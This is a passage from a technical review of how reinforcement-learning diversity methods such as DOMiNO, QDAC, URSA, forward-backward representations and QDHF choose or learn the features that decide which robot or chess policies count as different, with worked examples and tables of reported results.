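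The evidence for these styles is visual. In 2021 Zahavy and colleagues assessed diversity only by watching the policies, saying that researchers in the field do not agree on a metric. The DOMiNO paper adds feature distances, but the algorithm maximises those distances.

The advantage of recording every joint is that nobody has to think of three-legged standing beforehand. This works because joint positions already describe posture. Zahavy and colleagues expect DOMiNO's reliance on the environment's features to be a bigger limitation with images, where differences between raw pixels may not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour.

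The opposite approach is to record one or two quantities that the user cares about. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* presents an algorithm, QDAC, that depends on this. QDAC does not push policies apart. The user sets a range for the average of each feature, and training then works as follows:

1. Before each episode, the algorithm draws a target, z, at random from that range.
2. A single neural network, which takes z as an extra input, controls the body for the episode.
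3. The network learns to earn as much task reward as possible while keeping its average features within a small distance, δ, of z.
4. A multiplier puts more weight on reaching the target when the policy is too far from it, and more weight on the task reward once it is close enough.

DOMiNO maximises diversity with the task reward as a constraint, whereas QDAC maximises the task reward with the features as a constraint. The experiments used simulations of the two-legged Walker and Humanoid and the four-legged Ant. The task was always to move forward as fast as possible while using little energy.

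| Features at each step | Body | Range of targets | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each foot on the ground | Walker, Humanoid, Ant | 0 to 1 per foot | How much the body uses each leg |
| Velocity along two horizontal axes | Ant | −5 to 5 m/s on each axis | Speed and direction of travel |
| Height of the lowest foot | Humanoid | 0 to 0.25 m | How high it jumps |
| Cosine and sine of the body's heading | Humanoid | Any heading | Which way it faces while moving forward |

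The Humanoid is the most informative case because its body and reward are the same in three rows. With foot contacts as features, it learns to favour one leg or the other. With foot height, it jumps, since gravity prevents it from holding its feet at a constant height above the ground. With heading, it has to sidestep or moonwalk.

QDAC learned to make the Ant run backwards, one of its velocity targets, even though this goes directly against the task reward. DOMiNO could not have kept such a policy at an optimality ratio of 0.9, even if its features had given the policy a large diversity reward.

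Another experiment in the paper shows why the features have to be averaged. The researchers replaced the distance between the average features and the target with the distance at each step. A foot-contact feature is either 0 or 1 at any step, so it can never match a target of 0.6. The modified algorithm learned only to keep each foot always on the ground or always off it.

Overall, the paper reports 15% more diverse behaviours and 38% higher performance than the baselines. DOMiNO is not among these baselines. The diversity score measures how closely a policy reaches targets set by the user, and DOMiNO's policies do not take targets as input. The main comparison with DOMiNO is on adaptation to changed environments, where a version of QDAC did better with hurdles and altered friction but slightly worse with altered gravity. These tests could draw on a whole range of QDAC behaviours but only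 ten DOMiNO policies.

QDAC had the most difficulty with foot height. Two evolutionary algorithms, DCG-ME and QD-PG, came closer to the targets than standard QDAC did. The paper attributes this partly to the agent having to infer the height of its lowest foot, which its observations do not include. A sensible feature can therefore still give poor results if the agent cannot easily observe it.

### Frame of reference

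A designer who uses velocity or position as a feature must also choose the axes for measuring it. Cheng and colleagues trained DOMiNiC, their extension of DOMiNO, to guide a four-legged robot called Solo12 past a box to a target. In their first experiment, the features were the direction of the robot's velocity relative to its own body, so a robot walking forwards had the features (1, 0) whether it was heading north or east.

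An invented example shows what this choice does. Suppose the target is 2 m straight ahead, and the robot moves at constant speed. In a detour, it travels at 45° to the direct line for the first half and turns back towards the target for the second half. The averages over each run are:

| Run | Direction, room axes | Direction, body axes | Sideways position, room axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, walking forwards | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 m |
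| Detour to the left, walking forwards | (0.71, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 m |
| Detour to the right, walking forwards | (0.71, 0) | (1, 0) | −0.5 m |
| Straight, body turned 45° to the left | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) | 0 m |

In body axes, the three routes walked forwards are identical, and only the robot that moves at an angle to its own body differs. In room axes, a detour differs from the straight route, but left and right detours have the same average because the sideways movements cancel within each one. Discounting, which DOMiNiC uses, would separate them somewhat by giving the outward half more weight. The sideways position separates left from right directly but does not distinguish the two straight runs.

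Cheng and colleagues chose body axes because they wanted the robot to approach the target in different orientations. In simulation it did, and it also took different routes. Some skills jumped onto the box and others went round it. The features do not reward the robot for taking a detour while walking forwards, so the different routes were probably a side effect of the different orientations. When the target distance, ℓ₀, was small, every skill took the shortest route, over the box.

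The skills also worked on the real robot, with a box 1.4 m wide and 18 cm high. Some skills took the robot over the box, and others took it around the left or right side. The skill closest to the expert policy, which was trained on the task rewards alone, never took a detour.

A second experiment used the velocity of the robot's body and the angles of its joints as features, with the aim of producing different joint configurations. The paper reports returns and feature distances but shows the behaviours only in videos, so it describes the postures in less detail than the routes. Cheng and colleagues included both experiments to show that the feature map matters, even though in principle it "can be chosen arbitrarily".

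### Room to differ

Features can produce only those differences that the constraints allow. DOMiNO has one extrinsic reward and one optimality ratio, so a policy may give up any part of the reward as long as the total stays high enough. That is risky for a real robot, whose reward covers both reaching the target and not damaging its motors. DOMiNiC therefore divides the reward into three groups, each with its own ratio and multiplier:

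- The task reward depends on being close to the target and facing the right way. The robot receives it only in the last second of a six-second episode, so it can take any route and use any gait.
- The regularisation reward discourages jerky actions, large torques, tilting, standing still far from the target, and touching anything with parts other than the feet.
- The style reward is for facing the target, moving towards it and keeping the joints near their default angles. The robot can complete the task without any of these.

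In the experiment with different routes, the ratios were 0.9 for the task, 0.8 for regularisation and 0.7 for style. The weight on the diversity reward is one minus the largest of the three values of σ(μ), so one badly violated constraint is enough to suppress it.

The style ratio has to suit the features. The style reward encourages the robot to face the target and move towards it, but the direction features reward some skills for moving the robot at an angle to its body. In the second experiment, the default joint angles conflict with the joint-angle features in the same way. If Cheng and colleagues had set the style ratio close to 1, the robot would have had little freedom to differ in the ways they had chosen to measure.

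In tests with ratios of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for each group, looser constraints gave more diversity. The groups were not independent, however, since enforcing the task and regularisation constraints also kept the style reward well above its minimum. The regularisation reward was the hardest to hold at a chosen level, possibly because it is the product of five terms, so a low value in one lowers the whole reward.

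### Scale

The same tests used values of ℓ₀ from 10 to 40, whereas the main DOMiNO experiments on the standing walker used 1. DOMiNiC's skills were not necessarily 10 to 40 times as diverse.

DOMiNiC measures distance between discounted sums of features, whereas DOMiNO uses averages. At γ = 0.99, the sums are about 100 times larger than the averages, so DOMiNiC's values would be 0.1 to 0.4 on DOMiNO's scale. The converted numbers are still not comparable, because the two systems record different quantities on different bodies, and the distance depends on the units.

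A target distance is easier to interpret when the user works out what it would mean for the robot's body. If Solo12's joint angles are in radians and its velocity is the same under two skills, an average distance of 0.4 could mean that one joint differs by 0.4 radians (23°), or that all twelve differ by about 0.12 radians (7°) each. A user could also set the target distance ℓ₀ by measuring the distance between two behaviours that are only just different enough.

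DOMiNiC's second feature map combines velocities and joint angles in one distance, so its designers implicitly decided how many radians count as much as one metre per second. QDAC avoids this by using one kind of feature at a time, but its users still have to decide how close to a target is close enough. In the QDAC paper's performance scores, the tolerance is 0.1 for foot contact on the two-legged bodies, 2.5 cm for foot height and 1 m/s for velocity. If a user asks the Ant for 2 m/s straight ahead and it averages 2.9 m/s, the request counts as met.

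Averaging angles raises another difficulty. If the Humanoid faces backwards and wobbles between 179° and −179°, its average angle is 0°, the same as if it faced forwards. QDAC's cosine and sine features avoid this, because their averages are close to (−1, 0) for the wobbling Humanoid and (1, 0) for one that faces forwards. They still cannot distinguish a body that spins steadily from one that faces left half the time and right the other half, since both average (0, 0).

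### What to leave out

*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest account of leaving features out. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, using a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. The extended version is a team of ten players that share one network. Player 0 trains only to win. The other nine also receive DOMiNO's Van der Waals diversity reward, with a fixed weight instead of the optimality constraint.

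AlphaZero's network receives the current position, some earlier positions, whose turn it is, castling rights, and a counter for the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The diversity features keep only the locations of the pieces and the castling rights. A player's successor features therefore measure how much of the game each kind of piece spends on each square. Zahavy and colleagues left out the earlier positions because they were redundant. They left out the turn and the counter because these change predictably and largely independently of the rest.

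Most of these decisions make sense given the effects of copying and averaging features. Over a whole game, earlier positions have almost the same averages as current ones, so including them would have duplicated the piece features and reduced the relative weight of castling rights. The turn feature averages about one half for every player, so it would have added almost nothing. The counter could have caused harm, because a player could have made itself look different by moving pieces back and forth without purpose to raise the counter's average.

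Player 3 castled later than most and sometimes on the queen's side. Player 5 tended to advance the pawn in front of its king's knight and place a bishop behind it. These differences show that the reward worked, but they are weak evidence of different styles of play, because the features themselves record castling rights and piece locations.

The players' opening moves are better evidence of diversity. In 3,233 standard openings, the team chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position when each player searched 400 possible continuations before moving. The average was 1.26 with one continuation and 1.65 with 100,000. The players had trained with 400, so the diversity may partly depend on that setting.

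The team also used response diversity, which does not depend on features. A matchmaker chooses each player's opponents during training so that players learn to respond to different opposition. The more advanced matchmakers gave no substantial gain over simple ones. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that this is because chess is largely transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A usually beats C. Response diversity could be more useful in games that resemble rock-paper-scissors.

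Five sets of puzzles that are difficult for chess programs tested whether the differences between players were useful. Each player searched for a move, and a rule used the search results to choose one player's answer. In a smaller configuration with five players, the team solved more puzzles than player 0 in all five sets, by 0.9 to 11.1 percentage points. With ten players and a much longer search, the team's lead over player 0 was 9.2 points on one set, 1.7 on another, and almost nothing on the other three.

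In matches against ordinary AlphaZero, player 0 was 29.6 Elo points stronger. (Elo is the standard chess rating; a 50-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 57%.) Choosing a player for each opening raised the lead to 50.3 points, and choosing with knowledge of the results would have raised it to 60.3. The 50.3 figure is generous because the choice of player for each game used the results of hundreds of other games from the same opening.

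It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from these particular features. Player 0 improved without receiving any diversity reward, probably because it trained on more varied games. Three ordinary AlphaZero networks, trained from different random starting points, also solved more puzzles together than one did, although three diverse teams gained considerably more. The experiments tested only one feature map, so they do not show whether piece locations were a better choice than alternatives such as which pieces attack each other.

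### Control and foresight

The main benefit of features written by hand is that people can understand them. If two chess players are far apart, a user can see from their successor features that one keeps a bishop on a different square. A designer can also check for blind spots before training by calculating the average features of a few behaviours that ought to count as different, as in the table of routes above. Features with a clear meaning also give the user control. With QDAC, the user can ask for a gait that has the left foot on the ground 10% of the time and the right foot 60%.

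Choosing features by hand requires the designer to know in advance which differences matter. A designer who considers only foot contact, for example, will get a moonwalk only by accident. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* acknowledges that choosing features takes expert knowledge of the task, and suggests learning them as future work.

Recording every joint requires less foresight than choosing a few features, but it gives the user less control over which differences count most. A narrow set of features is therefore better when the user already knows what should vary, for example when a robot must be able to pass an obstacle on either side. An engineer who wants several gaits to choose from but doesn't yet know what a good one looks like has more reason to start by recording every joint.

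## Learning the features instead

A trained neural network can supply the features, so nobody has to list joints or foot contacts. The designer still chooses the network's inputs, training loss and training data, as well as the number of features and their scale. Each of these choices can change which policies end up far apart.

Zahavy and colleagues tried learned features in one experiment with DOMiNO, on the standing walker. The agent's network has a torso, a group of layers that processes the observations before other layers choose actions and predict rewards. One version of the agent used the usual joint positions and velocities as φ. The other version used the output of the torso, called the embedding. The researchers trained both versions with 20 random seeds and measured the diversity of the resulting sets in both spaces:

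| | Trained on observations | Trained on the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Measured in observations | 1.21 ± 0.05 | 1.01 ± 0.05 |
| Measured in the embedding | 2.14 ± 0.09 | 2.35 ± 0.09 |

Zahavy and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of agent achieve comparable diversity in either space, and that learned embeddings can therefore produce meaningful diversity. They describe the experiment as a proof of principle.

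The numbers are comparable only within a row, because the rows use different units. In each row, the agents trained on the space being measured did better. Agents trained on the embedding reached 83% of the other agents' distance in observations, and agents trained on observations reached 91% of the other agents' distance in the embedding.

The table leaves out agents trained without a diversity reward, so it does not show how much of each distance the diversity reward produced. That baseline is probably low, since ten policies trained on the standing reward alone all stood the same way. A more serious gap is that nobody judged whether the sets looked equally diverse. The torso also takes the same joint positions and velocities as input and learns from the same standing task, so some agreement between the two spaces is unsurprising. A torso with random weights might have agreed with the observations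 about as well.

### Compressing the observations

An autoencoder is one of the simplest ways to learn features without a task. An encoder, φ, compresses the state, s, into a short vector, and a decoder, f, tries to reconstruct the state from it. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, give the loss as the average of

‖f(φ(s)) − s‖².

This is a squared distance between states, so it depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose the walker's data have two unrelated inputs. "Both feet down" equals 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its variance is about 0.19. Speed is 1.0 m/s half the time and 1.6 m/s otherwise, so its variance is 0.09. A linear autoencoder with one feature keeps the input with the larger variance, which is foot contact. If the designer records speed in kilometres per hour, its variance becomes about 1.17, and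 the autoencoder keeps speed instead. A change of units can therefore determine whether the features contain a difference between policies at all, as well as how much that difference counts.

One advantage of an encoder over raw observations is that it is usually nonlinear, so its output can depend on combinations of inputs, such as whether both legs are bent at once, without the designer adding products of features.

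*URSA*, a method that Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, tested on a real four-legged robot, uses a variational autoencoder, which adds noise to the compressed vector during training. The method extends QDAC but finds its own targets instead of taking them from the user:

1. The encoder turns the robot's joint angles and torso height at each step into two numbers.
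2. If the robot is in a safe state, meaning that it is sufficiently upright, the method adds this pair of numbers to a repertoire of 4,096 pairs. It then removes whichever pair is closest to its neighbour, so the repertoire spreads out.
3. The method draws a target from near one of the pairs in the repertoire.
4. The policy trains to reach the target on average while earning task reward, as in QDAC.
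5. The encoder continues to train on the states in the repertoire.

The robot, a Unitree A1, learned skills from five hours of real-world data, ranging from gaits with the torso near the ground to more agile walking. In simulation, URSA covered four times as much of the space of average joint angles as the baselines. One baseline, DOMiNiC, which extends DOMiNO to robots, had eight policies. A region counted as covered if at least one skill's average fell inside it, so DOMiNiC could cover at most eight regions in each projection of the space, while URSA aimed for 512 distinct skills. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about whether the learned features were better than hand-written ones.

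The tests on damaged robots are more informative because they measure task reward. The researchers disabled single joints or whole legs and gave URSA eight trials to find a skill in its repertoire that still worked. URSA did better than every baseline in five of nine simulated cases and three of five real ones, though the real-world results come from only two runs. When a whole leg failed in simulation, DOMiNiC's near-optimality constraint was more useful than URSA's larger range of skills.

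Grillotti and colleagues acknowledge that URSA's performance depends critically on which variables the encoder receives, and that choosing them requires "careful engineering and domain knowledge". If the designer left out the rear-leg joints, for example, the rear legs would probably behave less diversely, and the robot would cope less well with damage to them. They add that the best inputs for a given task are hard to predict. In their own experiment, they left out joint velocities and reduced thirteen inputs to two features, so many different postures must share the same pair of averages.

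### Guessing which policy is running

Some methods learn the features and the policies together. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (Hansen, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) introduced VISR. Like DIAYN, it maximises the mutual information between a policy's label and the states the policy visits, so that an observer who sees a state can guess which policy is running. In VISR, the label is a vector of weights, w, that turns features into a reward.

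Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a vector w of length 1 at random.
2. Run the policy that takes w as an extra input, with a reward of φ(s)·w at each step.
3. Adjust φ so that φ(s) points more nearly in the direction of w in the states that this policy visited.

VISR trains φ by minimizing the average of −log q(w | s), where q is the network's estimate of the probability of w given the state s. It restricts φ(s) to length 1 and gives q a form in which log q(w | s) equals φ(s)·w plus a constant. The same features therefore identify the policy and define its reward.

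Hansen and colleagues argue that learning features before the later tasks are known requires some assumption about what rewards will depend on. They chose this loss because it builds in the assumption that rewards will depend on what the agent can control. For example, a background that the agent cannot affect gives no information about w, so representing it in φ would not reduce the loss, whereas an autoencoder would use part of its capacity to reconstruct it.

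The same bias can make tiny differences look large. Suppose two walkers stand identically except that one always bends its left knee 2° more, and their labels are w and −w. A flexible network can tell the two angles apart, so it can output w in every state of one policy and −w in every state of the other. The feature distance between the policies is then 2, the largest possible when every feature vector has length 1, even though the knee angles differ by only about 0.035 radians. Both policies already receive the maximum reward of 1 at every step, so making them more different cannot increase the reward.

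Once φ can recover the label perfectly, the distance between two policies is the distance between their randomly drawn labels. A large distance then shows that the policies are distinguishable, but not how much they differ in ways the user cares about.

The features also depend on which states the agent reaches during training. *APS* (2021), which builds on VISR, identifies inefficient exploration as VISR's weakness. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, note a dispute over whether DIAYN and APS learn without information about the task. In some common environments, the end of an episode is closely related to the later task, and results drop sharply without that signal. For example, ending episodes when a robot falls gives the agent information about staying upright.

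### Learning from the order of states

Another group of methods uses the order in which states occur. Laplacian features get their name from an operator that describes how a function changes along the paths of an exploring agent. They give similar values to consecutive states while keeping the states as a whole spread out. Bendib and colleagues write the loss as

average of ‖φ(sₜ) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖² + average of [(φ(s)·φ(s′))² − ‖φ(s)‖² − ‖φ(s′)‖²],

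where sₜ and sₜ₊₁ are consecutive states and s and s′ are two states drawn separately from the data. The first term penalises features that change quickly. The second prevents the network from giving every state the value zero, and encourages different features to carry different information.

An invented example shows what this means for gaits. Suppose the data consist of long runs in which the walker's speed stays constant, and "both feet down" switches between 0 and 1 every ten steps. Scale both features to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The contact feature now jumps by 2 every ten steps, so its average squared change is 0.4 per step. The speed feature does not change within a run, so its average squared change is zero. Speed therefore gives a lower loss than contact. (A constant feature also never changes, but it adds nothing to any distance.)

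A network trained this way with only one feature besides the constant would distinguish the walk at 1.0 m/s from the walk at 1.6 m/s, but not the walk from the hop. With enough features, it would also represent contact. The number of features therefore determines how quickly a quantity can change and still be represented.

The second term of the loss also sets the scale by giving a slowly changing feature a variance of about 1 across the data, whatever its original units. This removes the choice between metres per second and kilometres per hour, but makes the scale depend on the spread of the data. The two walks are 2 units apart if speeds in the data have a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, but 0.6 units apart if the standard deviation is 1 m/s.

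Forward-backward representations start from the successor measure, which gives the discounted number of future visits to each state after the agent takes action a in state s. The method learns two networks, F and B, whose inner product approximates these visits:

future visits to s⁺ ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s⁺) × ρ(s⁺),

where z selects the policy and ρ(s⁺) is how often s⁺ occurs in the training data. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes F as a summary of the trajectories that follow a state-action pair, and B as a summary of the routes that lead to a state. Two states are therefore close together in B when the agent tends to reach them from the same places and with the same policies.

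The loss comes from a recursive equation like the one for values. Future visits from the current step consist of the next state, s′, plus γ times the future visits from there. Training minimises

average of (F(s, a, z)·B(s⁺) − γ F̄(s′, a′, z)·B̄(s⁺))² − 2 × average of F(s, a, z)·B(s′),

where a′ is the policy's next action and the bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks. Nobody has to supply a feature map, because a rescaled version of B serves as φ and F contains the matching successor features.

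However, this loss leaves the feature distance undetermined. Doubling B and halving F does not change their product, and any other invertible linear map of B can also be cancelled by a matching change to F. Touati and colleagues therefore add a term that pushes the features in B towards a variance of 1 and no correlation with one another across the data. B can then change only by a rotation or reflection, which does not affect distances. The term is only a convenience for predicting future visits, but it determines which policies are far apart. It can also magnify a quantity that hardly varies in the data, since such a quantity needs a large multiplier to reach a variance of 1.

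### Transfer as a test of features

In the best-known comparison of these methods, Touati and colleagues (2022) tested ten ways of learning φ, as well as forward-backward representations, on 13 tasks from a benchmark for unsupervised reinforcement learning. The ten included random features, autoencoders, models that predict the next state, the APS criterion and Laplacian features.

Each method first learned from recorded experience without rewards. The researchers then revealed a task's reward, found the weighted sum of features that best fit it, and ran the policy the agent had already learned for those weights. For comparison, they trained an ordinary algorithm on the same data with the reward included.

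Forward-backward representations performed best and most consistently, reaching 85% of the reference score with a good dataset. Laplacian features also did well. Autoencoders, next-state models, contrastive learning and the APS criterion gave inconsistent results.

These results concern transfer to new tasks, where the scale of the features hardly matters. If the designer doubles one feature, the fitting step halves its weight, and the predicted reward stays the same. The weights can compensate in the same way for any invertible linear map of the features. Apart from effects on training, two feature maps that allow the same weighted sums should transfer equally well, even if they give every policy a different nearest neighbour. A good transfer score is therefore some evidence that the features contain useful information, but not that distances between policies' average features are sensible.

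Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, replaced the experimental comparison with a mathematical one. The analysis asks which features give the best average performance on a random task, for three distributions of tasks:

- The reward at each state-action pair is random noise, independent of the others.
- The agent has to reach one randomly chosen goal.
- A random number of rewards, positive or negative, lie at random places.

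The best features are the same for all three. They are the reward functions with the largest advantages relative to their size. An action's advantage is how much better it does than a reference policy's average action in the same state, so the choice of action matters most for these rewards.

In a deterministic environment with γ close to 1, they are the leading eigenfunctions of

Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)*, with Δ = I − γP.

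Here P averages a function over the next state-action pair under the reference policy, and Δ⁻¹ converts a reward into its long-run value. The asterisk marks an operator's time-reversed counterpart. Laplacian features use Δ + Δ* instead, which in general has different eigenfunctions. Ollivier suggests that Laplacian and forward-backward features did well in the 2022 comparison because they come closest to the optimum among the methods compared.

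The best features depend on the discount factor γ. When γ is near 1, they carry long-range information about the reward, and when γ is near 0, they carry short-range information that varies quickly from one step to the next. A designer who sets γ therefore also decides whether slow or fast differences get into a limited number of features.

Ollivier's result depends on strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps every policy close to the reference policy. The analysis becomes exact only as this penalty grows, whereas diversity methods look for policies that are far apart. The analysis also provides no algorithm for learning the optimal features.

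More importantly for diversity, the features are "best" only for those three distributions of tasks, which contain very little information about what a user wants. A random-noise reward is as likely to depend on a meaningless pattern of states as on whether the robot hops. Someone who wants a choice of gaits has much more specific tasks in mind. Performance also depends only on which weighted sums the features allow, so Ollivier can rescale the features to have unit variance and no correlation without losing generality, but this would change the distances between policies.

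### Recovering the true state

Contrastive successor features, or CSF, learn from changes between consecutive observations. As in VISR, the agent draws a vector z of length 1, here called a skill, and follows a policy that takes z as an input. The reward for moving from observation o to observation o′ is

(φ(o′) − φ(o))·z,

so the policy tries to move through feature space in the direction of z. The network φ trains on a contrastive loss. It learns to give the skill that produced a transition a higher score than other skills, where the score is the same inner product.

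METRA, an earlier method by Park and colleagues (2023), uses the same reward but requires the features of consecutive states to be at most one unit apart. The features of states n steps apart can then differ by at most n units. Behaviours therefore count as very different mainly when they lead to states that take a long time to reach, so a 2° bend of the knee, which takes only a step or two, cannot count as much as a walk across the room.

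Both methods therefore favour travel over style of movement. Over an episode, the changes φ(o′) − φ(o) add up to the difference between the last observation's features and the first's, so a walk and a hop that begin and end in the same states have the same total. If φ stays within a fixed range, the long-run average of the changes is zero for every policy, as it is for a knee's velocity. A designer using these features in DOMiNO would do better to average φ(o) itself.

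Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that CSF can recover the true state of the environment up to a linear map. In other words, φ(o) = Ls for some fixed matrix L, even if the agent sees only images. The proof makes these assumptions:

- Every change of state, s′ − s, has length 1, and taken over all skills, the changes are spread evenly over all directions.
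- Under a given skill z, the changes cluster around the direction of z in a particular bell-shaped pattern, called a von Mises–Fisher distribution.
- The skills together cover every dimension of the state.
- An ideal observer could tell from any transition which skill produced it.
- The observations contain all the information in the state, and vary continuously with it.
- The network uses the inner-product score and reaches the best possible value of the loss.

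The assumptions about state changes are the hardest to accept for a robot. A walker's joints move much further in some steps than in others, and physics makes some directions of change far more common. Reizinger and colleagues support these assumptions with earlier observations of CSF, but those observations were of changes in the learned features, not in the true state.

Their experiments are more encouraging. In simulations of a cheetah, an ant and a four-legged robot, they set the number of features equal to the number of state variables and fitted a linear map between the two. The fit was strong when the agent observed the state directly. With images of the four-legged robot, the features still fitted well, but changes between consecutive features fitted only moderately. (When the agent observes the state directly, copying the input would give a perfect fit, although the loss does not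 obviously encourage copying.)

A small, fixed set of skills led the ant to explore less and worsened the linear fit. Using fewer features than state variables also worsened the fit, but CSF still transferred well to new tasks.

Even if the assumptions held exactly, the theorem would not determine which policies are diverse, because it allows any fixed linear map between the true state and the learned features. If the true state averages for the walk A, the hop B and the faster walk A′ are contact c (the share of time with both feet down) and speed v (divided by 3 m/s), then A is 0.5 from B and 0.2 from A′. If the network learns the features c + 3v and c − 3v, the distance from A to B becomes 0.71 and the distance from A to A′ becomes 0.85, so A's nearest neighbour changes from A′ to B. A linear fit would still recover c and v perfectly, and the features would get the highest possible score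 on Reizinger and colleagues' test.

Even if a stronger theorem fixed L, the designer would still have to choose the features. If φ returned the true state exactly, the features would be the same as DOMiNO's defaults, in the simulator's units.

### Searching a learned space

Behavioral foundation models train one network to control a body in many different ways. The network takes a vector z as an extra input, and each value of z gives a different policy. Bendib and colleagues use such a model to build large collections of policies, in a method called BFM-QD. The model learns from recorded experience without rewards and then stays fixed. A search proceeds as follows:

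1. Choose a behaviour descriptor with two numbers, such as the share of time that each of the walker's feet touches the ground, and divide its range into a grid of 50 × 50 cells.
2. Pick vectors z from the collection, change them slightly, and run the resulting policies.
3. Place each policy in the cell that matches its descriptor, and keep it if it earns more task reward than the policy already there.
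4. Repeat this for 500 generations of 400 policies.

Earlier methods of this kind mostly search over the weights of a policy network, about 20,000 in these experiments, whereas BFM-QD searches over 50 numbers. The main measure is the QD-score, the sum of the task scores of the policies in all the filled cells.

The gain was small for the walker, where the ordinary search over weights already worked well. It was large for an ant in a maze and for a robot arm that had to move a cube, where searches over weights filled very little of the grid. The way of learning the features had a large effect too. The table gives QD-scores for one task in each environment, using the same search algorithm throughout:

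| What the search varies | Walker, running forward | Ant, saving energy | Arm, saving energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network weights | 14,177 | 6 | 2 |
| z, Laplacian features | 10,391 | 274 | 407 |
| z, BYOL-γ | 9,932 | 947 | 1,115 |
| z, TD-JEPA | 15,291 | 3,407 | 3,888 |
| z, forward-backward | 15,986 | 3,657 | 5,095 |
| z, BTD-FB | 17,546 | 3,637 | 4,963 |

BYOL-γ learns features by predicting the features of later and earlier states. TD-JEPA predicts the discounted sum of future features under a given policy. Losses of this kind can be minimised by making every feature zero, so the implementations add a term that keeps the features distinct. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) introduces BTD-FB, which keeps the forward-backward features but trains the policies on values of z taken from stretches of recorded behaviour. The usual method draws z evenly from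 all directions, which mostly gives rewards on which the available behaviours hardly differ.

Laplacian features did well in the 2022 transfer tests but were among the weakest here, and on the walker they did worse than a search over weights. Across the five models, those with better transfer still generally had higher QD-scores. But in the maze and cube tasks that Bendib and colleagues tracked during training, the QD-score rose sharply in the first 40,000 steps and soon levelled off, while transfer kept improving for much longer. They attribute this difference to transfer needing an accurate choice of z for each reward, whereas the search only needs a good range of behaviours to be available.

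The data limited that range. In the maze, performance fell steadily as the researchers replaced random exploration with expert behaviour, because experts follow a narrow set of routes. They also trained the model on data from one of their own diversity searches. The QD-score dropped from about 16,500 to 5,700 on the walker and from 61 to 46 in the maze, though the maze drop is within the variation between runs. Much of the search went into refining good policies, so its data covered fewer kinds of movement than data from an agent rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states.

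BFM-QD's learned space makes policies easier to find, but a hand-written descriptor, not the learned features, determines which policies count as different. Bendib and colleagues assume this descriptor is "given", as is standard for this kind of search. For the robot arm, they used four descriptors with the same pretrained model: the cube's position on the table, its sideways position and height, the angle and width of the grip, and the angles of two wrist joints. Two policies that put the cube in the same place with different grips compete for one cell under the first descriptor, but the collection can keep both under the third.

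## Using human judgements to set the features

People can often watch three clips and tell which two show the same gait, even if they cannot say which measurements separate a walk from a hop. Several methods use such comparisons to train a network, which learns features whose distances agree with the human judgements. Unlike an autoencoder, this network receives some information about what the user considers similar.

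### From answers to distances

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, describe a method called QDHF, which works as follows:

1. Show a person three behaviours and ask whether the second or the third is more like the first.
2. Train a network that turns each behaviour into a short vector, so that the one the person picked is closer to the first than the other is.
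3. Search for new behaviours, using these vectors to decide which ones count as different.
4. Ask about some of the new behaviours, retrain the network and continue the search.

Other methods ask people different questions. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) ask which two of three robot movements are most alike, because people are better at relative judgements than at scoring similarity. In *Diversity from Human Feedback*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2023) ask for both the most similar and the most different pair, which ranks all three pairs by similarity.

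Training in step 2 uses a triplet loss. If the person says that x₁ is more like x₂ than x₃, the loss is

max(0, m + D(x₁, x₂) − D(x₁, x₃)),

where D is the distance between the learned vectors and m is a fixed margin. The loss reaches zero once x₃ is further from x₁ than x₂ is, by at least m.

A person might say that the walk A from earlier is more like the faster walk A′ than the hop B. If the initial features are "both feet down" and speed in metres per second, A is 0.6 from A′ and 0.5 from B. With a margin of 0.2, the loss is 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.3. Halving the weight on speed brings A′ to 0.3 from A and leaves B at 0.5, so the loss falls to zero.

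Doubling the weight on contact would also bring the loss to zero, so one answer sets only an upper limit on the weight of speed relative to contact. If contact has a weight of 1 and speed a weight of b, then 0.6b must be less than 0.5, so b must be below about 0.83 (ignoring the margin). If the person also says that A is more like the hop than like a walk at 2.0 m/s, b must be above 0.5. With hand-written features, the choice of units sets this relative weight, often by accident.

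Human comparisons cannot set the overall scale of the features, because multiplying every feature by ten changes none of the answers. A DOMiNO user would still have to choose the target distance, ℓ₀.

### Tests with simulated judges

Most of the evidence comes from tests in which a program replaced the human judge. Ding and colleagues first tested QDHF on a simulated arm with ten joints and a small robot in a maze. The program compared behaviours by where the arm's tip or the robot ended up, making 1,000 judgements for the arm and 200 for the maze. QDHF used its learned vector as the behaviour descriptor in a grid search like BFM-QD's.

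The table gives QD-scores, scaled from 0 to 100 and always computed on the true positions. "Found" scores include every solution the search came across, and "kept" scores include only those in its final grid.

| Descriptor | Arm, found | Arm, kept | Maze, found | Maze, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA (best of four versions) | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |
| QDHF, all questions at the start | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
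| QDHF, questions in four rounds | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| True positions | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

AURORA learns its descriptor from the data without human judgements. With four rounds of questions, QDHF found almost as good a range of solutions as a search that used the true positions. But in the maze, the collection it kept was no better than those kept using the other learned descriptors, so many different end positions must have fallen in the same cell of its learned grid.

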